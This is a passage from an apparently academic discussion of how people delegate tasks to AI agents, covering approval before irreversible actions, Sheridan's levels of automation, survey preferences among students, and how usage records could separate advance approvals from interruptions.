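The students' complaint fits the reasoning about switching costs. Someone who hands over the reservoir gauges can take them back a minute later, but nobody can take back an email once the agent has sent it, so the person's last chance to exercise control comes just before the agent acts. Requiring approval at that point amounts to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts only if the human agrees.

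These ratings suggest that people do not want to give an AI agent everything at once. In a survey of 64 students from the same university, only 6 per cent preferred to delegate fully, while 42 per cent were comfortable sharing control and 33 per cent preferred mostly manual control with occasional help. But the experiment did not test either tendency. The researchers told students to use the agent for every job, so nobody could decline to hand one over, and each student did each job once, so nobody could take the next one back. The experiment therefore does not show whether a student who regretted delegating the email would have written the next one personally or kept using the agent.

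Usage records can show what ratings cannot, provided that they separate approving an agent's actions in advance from interrupting it while it works. Suppose a new user approves each of an agent's 50 actions and never interrupts, while an experienced user approves none in advance but interrupts four times. Someone who counted only approvals might conclude that the experienced user had left the task to the agent, even though the interruptions show that they were still watching it.

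If the same people interrupted agents more as they gained experience, simple persistence would describe their behavior poorly, because someone who has stopped thinking about a task has no reason to step in more often. Experienced users may also give agents harder work, which goes wrong more often, so the comparison would have to use tasks of similar difficulty. Users who stop an agent, correct it and let it continue exercise control without taking the task back, so they would need to be counted separately from users who reverse the handover by finishing the work by hand.
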